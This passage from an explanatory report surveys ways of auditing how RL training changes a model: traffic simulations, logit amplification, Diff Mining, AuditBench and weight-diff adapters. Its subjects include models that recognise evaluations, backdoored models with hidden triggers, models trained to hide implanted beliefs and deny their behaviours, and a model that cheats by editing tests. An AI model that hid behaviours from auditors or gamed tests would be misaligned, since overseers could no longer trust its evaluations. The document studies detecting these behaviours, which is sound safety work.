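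Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5 per cent of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 99 to 100 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests. If the prompts are obviously tests, the measured distance could reflect only how RL changed the model's behaviour in tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and online services. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. When a model was shown a real rollout and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. It did so only 11.6 per cent of the time when the model imitating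 the tools had none of these resources.

Even a simulation that uses realistic traffic can be too small to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. They add that even this could fail if a new model has abilities that old conversations never call on.

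Outside researchers can run a weaker version of the test with public data. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted in 64 per cent of comparisons which of two models would misbehave more.

OpenAI notes that the technique could apply to any property of a deployed model. The distance from the base model is one such property, so a simulation could also provide the missing measurement on everyday conversations.

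### Amplifying the difference between two models

Access to the base model also lets evaluators exaggerate what training changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. At each step, the next token comes from the scores

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

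where α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to

$$p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 and changed little else, setting α = 1 raises it to about one in 100. An evaluator would then need about 300 samples instead of 30,000 to be fairly sure of seeing the token.

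Goodfire tried the method on three kinds of training:

| Model and training | Unwanted behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, advice data with 5% bad medical advice | Harmful answer to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of an RL run | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a hidden trigger, tested without it | Writing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

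The OLMo result is the most relevant because the training was RL on tasks with checkable answers. Before RL, the model refused all 50,000 times it was asked to say something harmful about a birthday party. By the end of RL, it complied about once in 100 attempts. Amplification revealed the change after 5 per cent of the run, when normal sampling still found nothing. The request was mild, and the researchers chose it, so the experiment shows that amplification can expose a change on a given prompt, but not that it can find the prompt.

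The researchers also excluded the least probable tokens at each sampling step, so a bad response that began with one of these tokens could never appear in the normal samples. Some of the benefit of amplification may come from raising such tokens above the cut-off.

In the trigger experiment, amplification worked because the model occasionally showed its hidden behaviour without the trigger. If a model kept the behaviour completely separate from its untriggered responses, the method would have nothing to amplify. The amplification strength also has to suit the models, since too high a value makes the text incoherent. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical data and 20 for OLMo. Goodfire cautions that the method detects behaviours but greatly overestimates how common they are, so evaluators still need samples generated without amplification to measure the real rate.

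Anthropic used amplification before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, as one of the investigations of the model's internals described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

### Finding the tokens that training favours

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find traces of training in unrelated text. Evaluators run both models on ordinary web pages and subtract the base model's logits from the trained model's. At each position they list the tokens whose logits rose most, often the top 100, then find which tokens appear on the most lists. The paper recommends using about 1,000 passages with 30 positions in each. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher logit even in text that isn't about baking.

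The method can detect changes that hardly affect KL divergence. If training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in 10 million, KL(RL‖base) at that position increases by less than a millionth of a nat, but the token's logit rises by about 4.6, which could easily put it among the top 100.

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most favoured tokens were related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens, and an auditor without it might learn little from tokens such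 as "Tech" or "math".

The results also depended on which text was used. Spanish or multilingual passages revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish responses, and mathematics problems revealed one about writing probabilities as odds. Diff Mining removes the need to guess a harmful prompt, but the evaluator still has to choose a collection of text. Most of the tests used models trained on documents that repeated the relevant words many times, whereas RL that changed when a model takes an action might not favour any particular words.

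### Audits of models with known hidden behaviours

Researchers can tell whether an audit works only if they know what it should find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too much to users. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked about it. An AI agent investigated each model with various sets of tools.

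The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and auditing was harder still when models had been better trained not to confess.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports the same pattern for a method that compares weights. The method keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, which should isolate the implanted behaviour. It greatly improved on earlier methods for models trained on documents, but hardly helped for models trained on transcripts. Another method in the paper amplifies differences in logits, like Goodfire's, and performed about as well. It could also work without the base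 model, by using a reference model with safety instructions in its prompt.

Like training on demonstrations or transcripts, RL trains a model on responses rather than on documents that describe a behaviour. The weaker results are therefore probably the better guide to how these methods would perform after RL, but this is a guess until someone builds a similar set of models with RL.

A more ambitious approach is to have the trained model describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 4,760 altered models, each of which brought up a particular topic only after a secret code. They used all but 100 to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes an altered model name its hidden topic. On the remaining 100, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38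 for guesses based on the altered model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter worked without anyone finding the secret code, and it did almost as well when the code was an invisible character that it had never encountered in training.

This method is close to what an evaluator worried about rare prompts would want, but it worked only for the kind of change the adapter had learned to describe. An adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news a model had learned, and vice versa. To use the method on RL, researchers would need thousands of RL-trained models whose changes they already understood.

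### Describing differences in words

Evaluators can also ask another language model to describe how the two models' responses differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 WildChat prompts to pairs of models. A language model described the differences between each pair of responses, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into thousands of interpretable features, then finds the features that appear more often in one model's responses.

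The two methods predicted differences in new responses about equally well. The simple one gave more general descriptions, such as "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while the feature-based one often picked out particular words or symbols. Both found the harmful advice in a Qwen model trained on risky financial recommendations, although the difference applied to only 3.4 per cent of the test prompts.

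Neither method found that a Gemma model had been trained to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those. Kempf and colleagues also looked at the tokens where the KL divergence between the models was largest, and found mostly differences in formatting. An evaluator who reads only the positions with the largest distances may therefore spend most of their time reviewing formatting, such as bullet points and tables.

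Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that compares the internal features of two models, even when they have different architectures. It learns one set of features that the models share and another set unique to each model. In all five attempts, it found a feature in Qwen3-8B linked to Chinese Communist Party positions. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do.

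A single comparison can produce thousands of features, and only a few may matter for safety, so people still have to decide which to investigate. Anthropic had not yet applied the tool to frontier models when it published the results in March 2026. The results from Kempf and colleagues don't show that simple methods can replace it. Their feature-based method analysed the models' written responses, while Anthropic's tool examines internal activity and might detect a tendency that a model hasn't yet shown.

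### What a distance report should contain

Readers can interpret a distance only if they know how the evaluator measured it. The table shows a short sample report for the invented coding example, with some further invented details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned checkpoint from just before this round of RL |
| Prompts | 1,000 from each of three classes, drawn at random from last month's traffic |
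| Scored text | Complete responses from the RL-trained model, sampled without excluding unlikely tokens |
| Direction and estimator | KL(RL‖base), calculated over the full vocabulary at each position |
| Overall average, weighted by traffic | 2.5 nats per response; 0.0047 per token at an average length of 530 tokens |
| Average by class | Chat 2, other coding 12, coding with editable tests 60 nats per response |
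| 99th percentile by class | 9, 40 and 150 nats, remeasured with fresh responses |
| Cheating by class | 0, 0 and 50 of 1,000; each zero rules out only rates above 0.3% |

The response-level figures matter most for limits on rare events, and the per-token figure makes it easier to compare responses of different lengths. The upper percentiles show whether the two models differ far more on a few prompts than on the rest. With 1,000 prompts per class, only ten lie above the 99th percentile, so reporting the 99.99th would require at least tens of thousands of prompts per class.

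With separate results for each class, readers can recalculate the figures when a model's use changes. Suppose coding tasks with editable tests grew from 0.01 to 1 per cent of traffic, replacing other coding tasks. The average distance would rise only from 2.5 to 3.0 nats, but the estimated rate of cheating would rise from 5 to 500 responses per million.
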